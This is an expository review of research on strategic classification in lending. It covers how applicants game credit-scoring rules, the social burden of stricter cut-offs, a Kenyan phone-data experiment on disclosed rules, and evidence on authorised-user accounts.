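Raising the cut-off from 10 to 11 halves the lender's mistakes and adds 0.05 to the burden. Raising it to 12 removes the same number of mistakes but adds three times as much burden. At 13, both the lender and the applicants are worse off than at 12.

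Milli and colleagues prove that the pattern is general if the cost of changing features depends on the chance of repayment they indicate. Moving to features that indicate a higher chance must cost something, moving further must cost more, and moving down must be free. Any rule then works like a single cut-off on the chance of repayment, whereas the cut-off in Hardt and colleagues' game is on price. As the lender raises the cut-off, accuracy rises to a peak and then falls, while the burden on qualified people never falls. Every gain in accuracy over the naive rule therefore raises that burden. The commitment rule is the most accurate and has the highest burden of any cut-off a lender would sensibly consider.

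A lender could choose a cut-off in between, and refitting may lead it there. At a cut-off of 11, the people who have gamed their way up to 11 started between 9 and 11, and half of them repay. A lender that breaks even on them has no reason to change its rule. In the example, every cut-off from 11 to 12 is a retraining equilibrium, and 12 has the highest burden. Milli and colleagues also suggest that a lender could begin with the naive cut-off and raise it gradually, because people take time to learn how to game a new rule.

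The burden can also differ between groups. Suppose two groups have the same features, but any change costs one group twice as much as the other. The difference in their burdens, which Milli and colleagues call the social gap, then equals the lower-cost group's burden. In the table, that burden is 0.05 at a cut-off of 11 and 0.20 at 12, so the lender's last gain in accuracy quadruples the gap. A gap can also arise when costs are equal, if the people in one group who would repay tend to look riskier than those in the other.

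Milli and colleagues found such a difference in 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Among people who did not default over the next 18 to 24 months, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers across the whole range. Any single cut-off therefore puts a larger share of creditworthy Black borrowers below it than of creditworthy white borrowers.

Milli and colleagues turned scores into burdens by assuming that every extra point is equally hard to gain. The gap in burden between Black and white borrowers then grew as the cut-off rose. It grew faster if points were harder to gain, or if they were harder for Black borrowers to gain than for white borrowers. The second case is plausible because lower wages make it harder to pay down debt.

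The difference in scores comes from real borrowers, but nobody measured what it costs an applicant to raise a score by one point. Under the assumed formula, doubling that cost doubles the gap in burden, so the simulation shows the direction of the effect but not its size. The burden also leaves out people who would default, and it counts all spending by those who would repay as a cost. Milli and colleagues accept that the burden may be worth imposing if the rule also leads bad risks to become better ones.

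Closing the gap would be legally difficult. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) tests every pair of cut-offs from 1 to 100, one for each group, on the scores of 116,000 white and 16,000 Black people. If gaining points is equally hard for both groups, a lender can close the gap only by setting a lower cut-off for Black applicants, and American law forbids lenders to base decisions on race.

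### Applicants who do not respond exactly

Most of these results assume that applicants know the rule and respond to it exactly. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) point out in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that, under this assumption, applicants should cluster at a lender's cut-off and leave a gap just below it. In 2003, lenders commonly required a score of 620 for a prime-rate loan, but a large set of FICO scores from that year shows neither a cluster at 620 nor a gap below it.

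Jagadeesan and colleagues mention two similar cases. Yelp rounds restaurants' ratings to the nearest half star, and restaurants can post fake reviews, but the ratings show no significant jump at the rounding points. Scores in New York's high-school exit exams did jump at the pass marks, because teachers raised some pupils' scores while grading. The jumps disappeared after reforms largely stopped this. Teachers knew the cut-off and controlled the score, but a borrower who pays down a card cannot aim for exactly 620.

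The smooth distribution of credit scores contradicts the idea that borrowers raised their scores exactly to a single cut-off. Assuming that some applicants can raise their scores more easily than others does not remove the contradiction, because each applicant would still either reach the cut-off or not change their score. Borrowers may still have been gaming, however, because lenders may have used different cut-offs and other information, as Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge.

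A small departure from exact gaming can also change the results on refitting. Suppose the cut-off is 12 and a few applicants never game. After the others respond, only those few remain between 10 and 12, and they all repay. The refit therefore lowers the cut-off to 10. Applicants from 8 upwards then move up to 10 and default, so the lender has to raise the cut-off again.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that no cut-off is stable if some randomly chosen applicants never respond and all the others respond exactly. In their simulation of 100,000 people, the cut-off swung back and forth even when only about 1 per cent never gamed. By contrast, the linear score with *c* = 4 settled even though half the applicants could not game. With a linear score and quadratic costs, a small change in slope changes people's behaviour only slightly, whereas moving a cut-off slightly can change some people's behaviour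 completely.

Assuming exact responses can also make a lender too strict. If 60 per cent of the applicants in the table never game, the lender makes wrong decisions about 4 per cent of all applicants with a cut-off of 10, and about 6 per cent with a cut-off of 12. A lender that chooses 12 because it expects everyone to game therefore makes more mistakes and also imposes a burden of 0.20. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove a general version of this for all patterns of response in which nobody spends more than acceptance is worth and nobody loses a loan because the cut-off falls. Under mild further assumptions, exact gaming by everyone leads to the strictest cut-off of any such pattern, and so to the highest social burden.

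Jagadeesan and colleagues instead propose a model of noisy response, in which each applicant responds optimally to a randomly mistaken version of the rule. Some stop short of the cut-off and others go past it, so scores don't pile up at the cut-off or leave a gap below it. A stable cut-off then exists even if some people never game, and the lender's best cut-off is lower than under exact responses. To find that best cut-off, the lender must know how large people's mistakes are. The researchers suggest that it could learn this by studying individuals before it introduces the rule.

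But people's mistakes may not be random. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, model applicants who misjudge how much each feature counts, which can lead them to change too little or too much. Suppose a lender gives one feature a weight of 0.7 and another a weight of 0.3, and requires a weighted total of 10, but applicants believe that both weights are 0.5. An applicant with 8 on the first feature and 10 on the second thinks the total is 9 and raises each feature by 1. The real total goes from 8.6 to 9.6, which is not enough. An applicant with 10 and 8 makes the same change and goes from 9.4 to 10.4, which is more than necessary.

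In Ebrahimi and colleagues' user study, people tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one. They made larger mistakes when there were more features or when the weights were more unequal. When the weights were similar, some put extra effort into whichever feature started lower. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that a lender can lose from such mistakes, even though they make people worse at gaming the score. This happens if many good risks fall short of approval while many bad risks do more than they need to and are approved.

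Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, build a rule that allows for such mistakes. They draw on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. Their simulated applicants give losses more weight than gains, know only roughly how close they are to acceptance, and exaggerate small chances. Some give up when gaming would have been worthwhile, so a lender that expected them to try sets its cut-off too high. Others do more than an exact calculation would justify, so the lender's cut-off is too low. If some applicants in the earlier example spend 3 to get a loan worth only 2, a cut-off of 12 lets in people who started at 9. Jagadeesan and colleagues' result about the strictest cut-off assumes that no applicant does this.

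Lv and colleagues tested their rule on two sets of credit records, one with 30,000 credit-card customers and the other with 1,000 German borrowers. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

| Data | Simulated applicants | Rule that expects exact responses | Rule that expects biased responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | All exact | 76.1 | 77.0 |
| Credit cards | All biased | 69.5 | 82.4 |
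| Credit cards | One-fifth exact, the rest biased | 72.1 | 79.1 |
| German loans | All exact | 74.3 | 75.2 |
| German loans | All biased | 68.2 | 79.4 |
| German loans | One-fifth exact, the rest biased | 70.4 | 76.2 |

The second column of results is less impressive than it looks because Lv and colleagues gave the simulated applicants biases close to the ones their rule assumed, so the rule was nearly correct by design. The drop of about six points in the other column is more informative, because it shows how much accuracy a lender could lose by expecting exact responses from people with these biases. Oddly, the rule built for exact responses did slightly worse than its rival even when all applicants responded exactly, although the differences are smaller than the reported margins of error.

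They also used data from Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiments, which recorded how real people changed their features in a hiring task and a medical treatment task. Allowing for biases raised accuracy from 68.4 to 79.8 per cent in the hiring task and from 71.9 to 78.3 per cent in the medical one. It also halved the average distance between predicted and actual changes in the hiring task and cut it by about a third in the medical one. This is better evidence than the credit simulations because people chose these changes themselves, but none of them was applying for a loan.

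## Field experiments: what people do when a score pays or is shown to them

Some lenders offer digital credit, which means small loans through a mobile phone, and score applicants on records of their calls, texts, movements and apps. This gives applicants many new things to manipulate. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, cite a 2018 estimate that 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had a digital loan outstanding. They also cite reports that borrowers game the scores. In one, from Bloomberg in 2015, a swindler used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for several months, worked out its algorithm, took $30,000 in a day and vanished. In a later survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people said that wanting larger digital loans was among their top five reasons for keeping savings in mobile-money accounts.

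Neither report shows how common gaming is. The first concerns a single fraud, and the savers in the second may have been making themselves better able to repay rather than gaming the score.

Björkegren and colleagues wanted to test a commitment rule on people who could earn money by gaming it. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they built an app that imitated a digital lender. It recorded how people used their phones, predicted something about them and paid them according to the prediction. The *American Economic Review* published the study in 2026, according to the research index EconPapers.

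### Putting a price on phone habits

The Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, enrolled 1,557 adults who owned smartphones. They answered a survey, took a reasoning test and installed the app, which recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, such as when they called or texted and how often they charged the battery. Every Wednesday the app offered each participant a new "challenge" that ran until the following Tuesday. Participants received the money by phone a day later.

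For the first 19 weeks, the researchers mostly measured manipulation costs. In some weeks participants received a flat payment whatever they did, so the researchers could record how they behaved without incentives. In other weeks the app put a randomly chosen price on one behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, up to 250 shillings. A few prices were negative, so participants lost money each time they engaged in the behaviour.

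Random prices make the costs fairly simple to estimate. If costs are quadratic, a person paid a price *b* per action does *b*/*c* more actions, so dividing the price by the change in behaviour gives *c*. The table shows some of the estimates, in cents, and how many extra actions a week each implies for a typical participant paid one cent per action.

| Behaviour | Estimated *c* | Extra actions at one cent each |
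|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Sending or receiving a text in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| A call with somebody outside one's contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 |

On these estimates, outgoing calls are about 14 times as hard to change as outgoing texts. This ratio differs from the ratio of their prices on a phone bill because *c* also reflects effort and how quickly people run out of others to contact. Complicated features are much harder to change than simple ones. Anyone can send ten more texts, but changing the average length of one's evening calls takes planning.

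The individual estimates are rough. In a simple comparison made before the researchers fitted their cost model, the estimated effect of a one-cent reward was 24.5 extra texts, with a standard error of 16. But the rewarded behaviours moved together too consistently to be chance, and the responses rose roughly in proportion to the price, as quadratic costs imply. People reacted less to negative prices. Some rewards also changed other behaviours. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, participants sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to call them. The final cost model leaves out these side effects because the data were too noisy to measure most of them.

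Participants also differed in how easily they could change their habits. A person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as one at the 10th. People who described their technical skills as advanced had an advantage of only 9 per cent, so a lender could not have identified the best gamers by asking about technical skill.

### How the costs change the rule

The researchers then fitted two linear rules to predict each characteristic. One was a naive rule, fitted with Lasso to behaviour in the weeks with a flat payment. The other was a commitment rule, which they call "strategy-robust", based on the estimated costs and differences in gaming ability. Each rule used at most three features, partly so that participants could read it on a small screen.

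The two rules for predicting income gave these rewards, in cents:

| Behaviour | Naive rule | Commitment rule |
|---|---|---|
| Each text sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Each text received | +0.065 | 0 |
| Each text sent or received in the evening | 0 | −0.121 |
| Each call made | +0.625 | +0.542 |

In the clean data, people with higher incomes tended to make more calls, send fewer texts and receive more texts. The commitment rule reduces the weight on sent texts by almost three-quarters, because people can easily change how many they send. It drops received texts and puts some weight on evening texts, which are a little harder to change. Its weight on calls falls by only 13 per cent.

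According to the formula *b*/*c*, a typical participant facing the naive rule would send about 11 fewer texts and make one more call. This would raise their payment by about 5 cents, compared with 1 cent under the commitment rule. As in Frankel and Kartik's theory, the researchers expected most of the damage to come from differences between people, because some participants would gain several times as much as others.

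### Hidden and disclosed rules

In the last part of the experiment, the app told participants that they could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it guessed that they were, for example, high earners. It randomly assigned the target characteristic, the type of rule, and whether participants could see the rule. Those with a hidden rule saw only the target and the maximum payment. Those with a disclosed rule also saw the formula in words and a calculator with sliders for trying out different behaviour. An example formula in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) starts from 200 shillings, subtracts 1 for every 10 texts sent and another 1 for every 10 evening texts, and adds 5 for every 10 calls made.

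To keep the hidden rules hidden, the app never gave people a hidden rule for a target once they had seen a disclosed rule for the same target. People facing a hidden rule also could not tell whether it was naive or robust to gaming, so the researchers could use all of these people to evaluate both types.

The targets included income, marital status, technical skill, whether a person scored above the median on the reasoning test, and how many texts they had sent in their first week. Participants' phone use during the challenge could not change any of these records. Any change they made in response to the challenge was therefore gaming, and it did not affect how much the researchers wanted to pay them.

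Across all the targets, the average change in a rewarded behaviour was in the profitable direction in 75 per cent of cases when participants could see the formula, compared with 39 per cent when it was hidden. Most of these changes were individually too small to distinguish from chance. Participants who had to guess how a high earner uses a phone apparently guessed badly. On average they made fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, although neither change was statistically significant.

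The table gives the typical gap between what the app paid and what the researchers wanted to pay, averaged over all the targets. This gap is a root mean squared error, which counts large mistakes more heavily than small ones.

| Rule | Hidden | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Commitment | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the naive rule's error by 23 per cent (standard error 5.9 percentage points). The disclosed commitment rule's error was 9.3 per cent higher than the hidden naive rule's (standard error 4.2 points), which is the relevant comparison for a lender that now keeps a naive rule secret and is considering publishing a better one. Disclosure raised the commitment rule's own error by about 11 per cent. Measured as average squared error, the increases of 23 and 9.3 per cent are about 51 and 19 per cent.

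When both rules were public, the commitment rule was more accurate by 51 cents, or 11 per cent, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.021). When both were hidden, its advantage was only 7 cents, which could easily be chance. For income alone, the commitment rule did better by 19 cents when disclosed, but this result is also inconclusive because each group supplied fewer than a hundred weekly observations.

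Publishing the formula thus made both types of rule less accurate. In Ghalme and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, secrecy hurt the lender, because applicants who misjudged its cut-off lost the whole loan. In Kenya the payment changed gradually, so a wrong guess usually cost a participant little and did less damage to the prediction.

### Why the commitment rule did better

The cost model predicted the disclosed commitment rule's error well, at $4.02 compared with an actual $4.13. It greatly overestimated the naive rule's error, at $7.78 compared with an actual $4.64. People either gamed the naive rule less than the model predicted or gamed it in ways that hurt prediction less. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that the commitment rule works by avoiding weights that encourage gaming, so the cost estimates behind it may not need to be very precise.

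The researchers also checked which assumptions mattered. When they removed the unexplained differences in gaming ability from the model, it ranked the disclosed rules about as poorly as a model in which nobody responds. The ranking was much better with a moderate amount of this variation, but worsened again with too much. This supports the theoretical result that unequal gaming does most of the harm to prediction. It also means that the results depend on the size of those differences, which the researchers set partly by judgement. They picked a value large enough to make the two rules differ noticeably, then kept it for all but one week after seeing how participants behaved.

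A lender might prefer a cheaper way to estimate the costs of gaming than 19 weeks of experiments. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, most of them online workers in the United States, to predict how Kenyans would respond to different rewards. The costs implied by their answers had a correlation of 0.30 with the measured ones. In simulations of a disclosed rule for income, using these rough estimates gave an error of $3.64, compared with $3.88 when gaming was ignored. The estimates made no real difference for the reasoning test.

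The researchers simulated two other common defences. Dropping the features that are easiest to manipulate also removed useful information, since some of them, such as battery level, were among the better predictors of income or reasoning ability. Refitting the naive rule brought it close to the commitment rule after about four rounds, but further rounds made it worse. For the reasoning test, it eventually did worse than with no refitting. These simulations rely on the cost model, which predicted more damage to naive rules than the real experiment found, so they probably overstate the harm from refitting as well.

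### How far the Kenyan result extends

The researchers chose the targets partly because the two types of rule differed for them. That is reasonable for testing whether the difference matters, but the average advantage would probably be smaller for randomly chosen targets. The rules participants faced were also based on preliminary cost estimates, and most contained a small coding error. These flaws are unlikely to explain the result, because under the final model the median rule should still have delivered 90 per cent of the possible improvement.

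A check in the appendix supports the commitment rule's advantage more clearly than it supports the finding that disclosure reduces accuracy. It excludes participants whom the app had earlier paid to change one of the behaviours in the rule they later faced. Among the rest, the disclosed commitment rule was still more accurate than the disclosed naive rule, with errors of $4.11 and $4.68. But the hidden naive rule had an error of $5.12, so disclosure seems to have made the naive rule more accurate. The $5.12 figure is very imprecise, with a standard error of 45 cents, and oddly high, since the check excludes only 14 per cent of the observations. If it and the original $3.78 both came from simple averages of participants' squared errors, it could not exceed about $4.08. A few small groups may therefore carry a lot of weight in it.

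Phone use also predicted some of the targets poorly. In the clean data, ten features together explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in income or in results on the reasoning test, so paying everyone the same amount would have been almost as accurate for those two targets. A lender with a stronger predictor could lose more accuracy when people game it.

The average weekly payout under disclosed rules was between $3.50 and $4, close to the average digital loan in Kenya, which another study puts at $4.80. But participants did not have to repay the money, so the experiment contains no defaults. Someone who plans to take a loan and not repay it might try much harder to game the score than someone trying to earn a bonus.

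Each challenge also lasted only a week, and the targets changed, so participants had few chances to discover a trick and pass it on. Repeated applications to the same lender would probably produce more gaming. But few lenders supply their exact formula and a calculator, so gaming would be harder to start. Linear rules with three features are also much easier to understand than most commercial scores, and the experiment does not show whether the same correction would work for a complex model.

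### Showing borrowers their FICO score

Borrowers can raise their credit scores by paying bills on time, which is also the kind of behaviour the scores are meant to predict. The participants in Kenya had no such way to change the outcome behind their scores. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, tested whether drawing attention to the score makes people pay more reliably.

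The trial involved more than 400,000 customers of Sallie Mae, an American student lender. A randomly chosen treatment group received emails saying they could view their FICO score, and a control group did not. The trial measured the effect of sending the emails, including on people who ignored them. Comparing borrowers who chose to look with those who didn't would have been misleading, because careful borrowers may be more likely to check.

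Averaged over everyone who received them, the emails reduced late payments by less than one percentage point and raised FICO scores by less than one point. The effect on people who looked at their scores only because of an email must have been larger, since the average includes many people whom the emails did not prompt to look.

In a survey of some of the borrowers, those who had received the emails were less likely to overestimate their scores. Homonoff and colleagues think the messages may have worked by correcting excessive optimism. A borrower who believes their credit is excellent has little reason to worry about one late payment, but may start to worry after seeing a lower score than they expected.

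The fall in late payments looks more like improvement than gaming, because a lender benefits from being paid on time in a way it doesn't when a customer clears a card for a day. But some borrowers may have paid the debts that appear in their credit files and delayed unreported ones, such as money owed to relatives. Others may have borrowed elsewhere to stay up to date, which could postpone a default without preventing it. A small rise in the average score also doesn't show whether a given score still meant the same risk. To check that, researchers would have to compare later defaults between borrowers with the same score who did and didn't get the emails.

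### A loan that people take out to raise their score

Some lenders sell credit-builder loans, which are meant specifically for building a credit record. The lender keeps the money in a locked account while the customer makes monthly payments, then hands it over at the end. The customer ends up with some savings and a record of whether they paid. Burke, Jamison and colleagues (2023) studied one of these loans in *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, with 1,531 members of a credit union in St Louis.

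The study used an encouragement design. Some members could open the loan immediately, while others first had to complete an online course in personal finance. More people in the first group took the loan. Comparing everyone in the two groups, whether or not they took the loan, separates the loan's effect from the possibility that people who want one are already getting their finances in order.

On average, the loan had no detectable effect on whether people had a credit score or on how high it was. But it helped people who had no outstanding loans at the start and hurt people who already had loans. In *Targeting Credit Builder Loans* (2020), its report on the same trial, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported that the loan made people without existing debt 24 per cent more likely to have a score. Those with existing debt seemed to struggle to fit another monthly payment into their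 budgets, and some fell behind on other loans.

Burke and colleagues studied a loan that people take out to raise their credit scores, and found that scores predicted repayment as well as before even though people were trying to raise them. The loan tended to attract people whose credit was going to improve anyway, so taking one was itself a useful signal. It also added payments, made or missed, to files that had contained little evidence, which made credit histories more precise.

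The loan is harder to game than a one-day card payment because it requires the behaviour that lenders want to know about. Someone who takes it out only to raise their score must still make a year of payments, and may end up with a lower score if they cannot. For borrowers with other debts, however, the loan may have caused some of the repayment problems it recorded. A missed payment then shows that the borrower could not afford the extra bill, but not necessarily that they were a bad risk before taking out the loan.

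### Why publicity hurt one prediction and helped some borrowers

The three experiments changed different things and measured different results.

| Experiment | What varied at random | Could participants change the predicted outcome? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan phone app | Prices for single behaviours, then the rule and its disclosure | No | Disclosure made predictions less accurate |
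| FICO emails | Messages about the availability of a score | Yes, by paying on time | Slightly fewer late payments and slightly higher scores |
| Credit-builder loan | How easily people could open the loan | Yes, for better or worse | No average change in scores, which stayed as predictive |

In Kenya, sending fewer texts could make a person look richer without making them richer, so the app paid only for changes in proxies. The student borrowers could raise their scores by doing something useful to the lender, and the most familiar way is paying on time. The credit-builder loan fell between these two cases because it let people show that they could repay, but the extra bill made repayment harder for some.

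The two experiments also gave people different information. The Kenyan participants saw exactly how much each text or call was worth, which helped them find the easiest way to earn more. Borrowers who get an email about their FICO score can learn how they are doing, but not how much each entry in their file counts. If Sallie Mae had sent its customers a formula and a calculator, more of them might have found ways to raise their scores without repaying their loans more reliably.

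These results are compatible. Björkegren and colleagues measured prediction error while the outcomes stayed fixed, whereas Homonoff and colleagues measured payments and scores. The same emails could have persuaded some borrowers to pay on time and others to make their balances look smaller. Average behaviour would then improve, but the score would predict default less accurately.

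## Borrowers whose scores rise without their risk falling

An authorised user may use a cardholder's credit card but has no legal duty to pay the bill. In the United States, the account usually appears in both people's credit files, and it can raise the authorised user's score even if they never use the card. Unlike a credit-builder loan, which requires the customer to make payments, an authorised-user account can add years of somebody else's payments to a person's file. Researchers can therefore ask how many points those payments add and whether the authorised user then repays as reliably as other borrowers with the same score.

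### How a file acquires somebody else's history

Credit bureaus record an account's whole history on an authorised user's file, including the years before the user joined. Suppose a woman opened her only card a year ago and owes $500 on a $1,000 limit. Her father adds her to a card he has held for 16 years, with a $15,000 limit and almost no balance. Her oldest account is now 16 years old, and her utilisation has fallen from 50 per cent to about 3. Her income and debts have not changed. Experian, one of the three bureaus, explains both effects to consumers in *Will Being an Authorized User Help My Credit?*

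The rule behind the practice was originally meant to help wives who applied for credit and had no record, because lenders in the early 1970s often reported a couple's account in the husband's name alone. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) describes how the Federal Reserve responded with Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since 1975, a lender that sends data to the bureaus has had to report an account for a spouse who is an authorised user as well as for the cardholder. Lenders must also consider such accounts when they assess an application, if the information is available. The Federal Reserve reasoned that some states make one spouse liable for the other's debts, and that a wife who used the account often did as much as her husband to keep up the payments.

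Regulation B protects only spouses, but lenders generally report every authorised user and don't indicate which ones are married to the cardholder. A wife, a teenage son and a stranger therefore produce the same entry. Since lenders must consider the wife's account but cannot identify it, they may have to consider all three. The FICO score traditionally gave authorised-user accounts the same weight as a person's own accounts.

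In 2007, companies began to sell authorized-user status on credit card accounts, a practice called piggybacking. According to industry sources that Avery and colleagues cite, a buyer paid $1,000 to $2,000, and the cardholder could earn about $200 a month. The buyer received no card or account number, so could not spend on the account. The sellers looked for accounts from two years to decades old, often with limits above $50,000. This is a pure form of gaming, since the buyer's score can rise while the fee leaves them slightly poorer.

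The rating agency Fitch reported in 2007 that some borrowers who had defaulted on their mortgages despite high FICO scores had authorised-user accounts in their credit files. This is weak evidence of harm, because many people who repay also have such accounts. Fair Isaac still revised its model to give them less weight, and VantageScore excluded them, although Regulation B appeared to require counting them. By 2010 the Federal Trade Commission had taken no action against the companies selling access to these accounts.

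### What an old account is worth

Avery and colleagues, all economists at the Federal Reserve, measured how much an authorised-user account could raise a score. They used about 300,000 TransUnion files from June 2003, updated at the end of 2004. The files came from the same collection as the scores in Milli and colleagues' study of social burden. Commercial formulas are secret, so the economists used a model that Federal Reserve staff had built by imitating the industry's methods. It scores people from 0 to 100 by their rank in the population, and one point is worth roughly five FICO points.

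Of the 232,467 people with enough recent activity to score, 35 per cent had at least one authorised-user account. The share was 54 per cent among married women, 43 per cent among married men and a little over 20 per cent among single people. It was twice as high among white people as among Black people.

Most of these accounts made little difference to scores. When the researchers deleted them from the files without changing the model, the people who had them lost half a point on average, and the median change was zero. Many already had long records of their own, so another card added little. Some had joined accounts with high balances or late payments, which lowered their scores.

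A buyer, however, can choose a better account than most people's relatives have, so Avery and colleagues added an imaginary card to every file. It dated from March 1987 and had a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and a perfect payment record. Its age and limit were at the 90th percentile of real accounts. The table shows the average gain for several groups, with a rough conversion to FICO points.

| Borrowers | Average score before | Average gain | Gain in FICO points |
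|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50.0 | 6.9 | 35 |
| Oldest account less than two years old | 37.9 | 22.4 | 112 |
| No more than two accounts of their own | 44.6 | 19.4 | 97 |
| More than ten accounts | 53.7 | 3.5 | 17 |
| Two or more recent delinquencies | 11.3 | 5.8 | 29 |

One excellent card greatly raises the score of a borrower whose credit file has only two others. It helps a borrower with a record of late payments much less, because the late payments stay on the file.

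The gain also varied unevenly with a person's starting score, as the following estimates from Avery and colleagues show.

| Starting score | Average gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 |
| 6 | 10.2 |
| 24 | 4.5 |
| 43 | 12.7 |
| 61 | 10.5 |
| 82 | 4.0 |
| 98 | −1.4 |

In Gamba and Hennessy's theory, borrowers with low scores game most because each extra point saves them more interest. Here the people who could gain the most points were nearer the middle, so the incentive to buy an account depends on both the number of points and how much each is worth. Some people at the top lost points because the model used separate equations for short files, long clean files and files with serious problems. An extra account could move somebody from the first group into another where the rest of their record looked worse. About 1 per cent of people lost points in this way.

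Near a cut-off, a few points can move a borrower into a higher band. The imaginary card moved 27 per cent of subprime borrowers into near-prime and about a third of near-prime borrowers into prime. A stranger's account helped borrowers with little credit history much more than those with a bad one. Half of the subprime borrowers with no more than two accounts moved up at least one band, compared with only 8 per cent of those with two or more recent delinquencies.

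These figures are close to an upper limit for an ordinary card, though the sellers sometimes offered higher credit limits. They are also estimates of what people could have gained. Avery and colleagues did not try to count the people who bought, because buyers are difficult or impossible to identify in bureau data.

### Useful on average and cheap to fake

A scoring company can ignore all authorised-user accounts so that people can't benefit from them. To test how this would affect accuracy, Avery and colleagues refitted their model without those accounts and compared how well the two versions predicted repayment on new accounts that people opened in their own names.

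They measured accuracy with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the gap between the percentages of bad and good borrowers who fall below the cut-off that best separates them. If 70 per cent of the bad borrowers and 13 per cent of the good ones fall below it, the statistic is 57. Dropping authorised-user accounts barely lowered the statistic overall, from 57.1 to 57.0. It fell more, from 42.7 to 40.2, for people with two accounts or fewer, who had hardly any record of their own, but rose from 51.6 to 53.6 for people with three to five accounts.

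Authorised-user accounts may predict repayment mainly when two people share a household's money. Without these accounts, the statistic fell from 61.0 to 59.8 for married people but rose from 52.9 to 53.9 for single people. The differences are small, and a second measure of fit barely changed for either group, so this is weak evidence at most. If the interpretation is right, the accounts that Congress and the Federal Reserve wanted lenders to count are also the ones that help predict repayment, but the bureaus cannot tell which accounts these are.

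Family ties may also help explain why these accounts predict risk. People who had them also had higher VantageScores, averaging 784 against 729, even though VantageScore ignored the accounts. Ghent and Kudlyak (2016), in *Intergenerational Linkages in Household Credit*, compared parents' credit scores when their children were 19 with the children's defaults by age 29. A parental score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 24 per cent lower likelihood of bankruptcy and a 36 per cent lower likelihood of other serious default. The link persisted after they allowed for the parents' income. A parent's good card can therefore help predict whether the child will repay, even if joining it does not make the child more reliable. Somebody who rents a stranger's card also gets its payment history, but that history is not evidence about their own parents' credit.

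An invented example shows why a lender may fail to notice the buyers. Suppose that, among applicants with short credit files, 12 per cent of those with no authorised-user account default, compared with 6 per cent of those on a relative's account and 20 per cent of those who bought access to one. If buyers make up a tenth of all authorised users, the group as a whole defaults at a rate of 7.4 per cent. That is still below 12 per cent, so a lender that refits its model will go on rewarding the account. The group's default rate stays below 12 per cent until buyers make up 43 per cent of it. Long before then, the lender badly underestimates each buyer's risk and charges genuine relatives slightly too much.

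Giving the accounts less weight, as FICO did, is a version of the underweighting that Frankel and Kartik recommend. The smaller reward could also deter buyers, who pay a fee, while relatives, who usually don't, stayed in the data. But the reward may have to be very small. According to estimates published on the personal-finance site Money (2026), 30 extra points would save about $13,265 in interest on a 30-year mortgage of $350,000, and about $340 on a five-year car loan of $25,000. If savings shrink in line with the points, a scoring company would have to cut the weight by about 85 per cent before a $2,000 fee stopped being worthwhile for the mortgage. For the car loan alone, the fee would not be worthwhile even at full weight. This comparison is rough, because the fees date from around 2007 and most of the mortgage savings arrive years after the fee is paid.

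Ignoring authorised-user accounts also harms people who never paid to be added to one. In Avery and colleagues' data, authorised users with no more than two accounts of their own lost about five points on average, equivalent to some 26 FICO points, when the new model left out their authorised-user accounts. The sample excluded people whose files contained only authorised-user accounts, who depend on them most. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Becoming Credit Visible* estimates that 26 million American adults, or 11 per cent, were "credit invisible", and it treats authorised-user accounts as one route to a first record.

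The records Avery and colleagues used also end in 2004, before the sellers appeared, so they contain almost no bought accounts. They show that authorised-user accounts were slightly informative before an organised market in them existed, and a later test could have a different result.

### Young people on a parent's card

Researchers at Rice University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison have since studied young authorised users using 16 years of credit data. As Money reported, about 16 per cent of 21-year-olds were authorised users, nearly double the share in 2010. Being an authorised user raised their scores by about 30 points compared with others their age, with gains ranging from 22 to 42 points depending on how long they had been on the account.

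The higher scores were associated with more borrowing. Authorised users were 2.7 percentage points more likely to get a car loan and 2.9 points more likely to get a mortgage. Family help, rather than higher scores, may explain some of the mortgage difference, since parents who add a child to their card may also help with the deposit on a house.

Among borrowers who began with the same score, authorised users were 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more likely to fall at least 90 days behind on a debt than people who had reached that score through their own borrowing. For those with long authorised-user histories, the difference was 1.7 to 1.9 points. Their scores tended to fall over the next few years, but by then some already had a car loan or mortgage. Family background does not easily explain the gap, because help from parents ought to make missed payments less common.

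The higher scores may also have let young people borrow more than they could manage, which could explain part of the difference. But extra borrowing is unlikely to explain all of it, because the comparison group had the same initial scores and presumably much the same access to loans.

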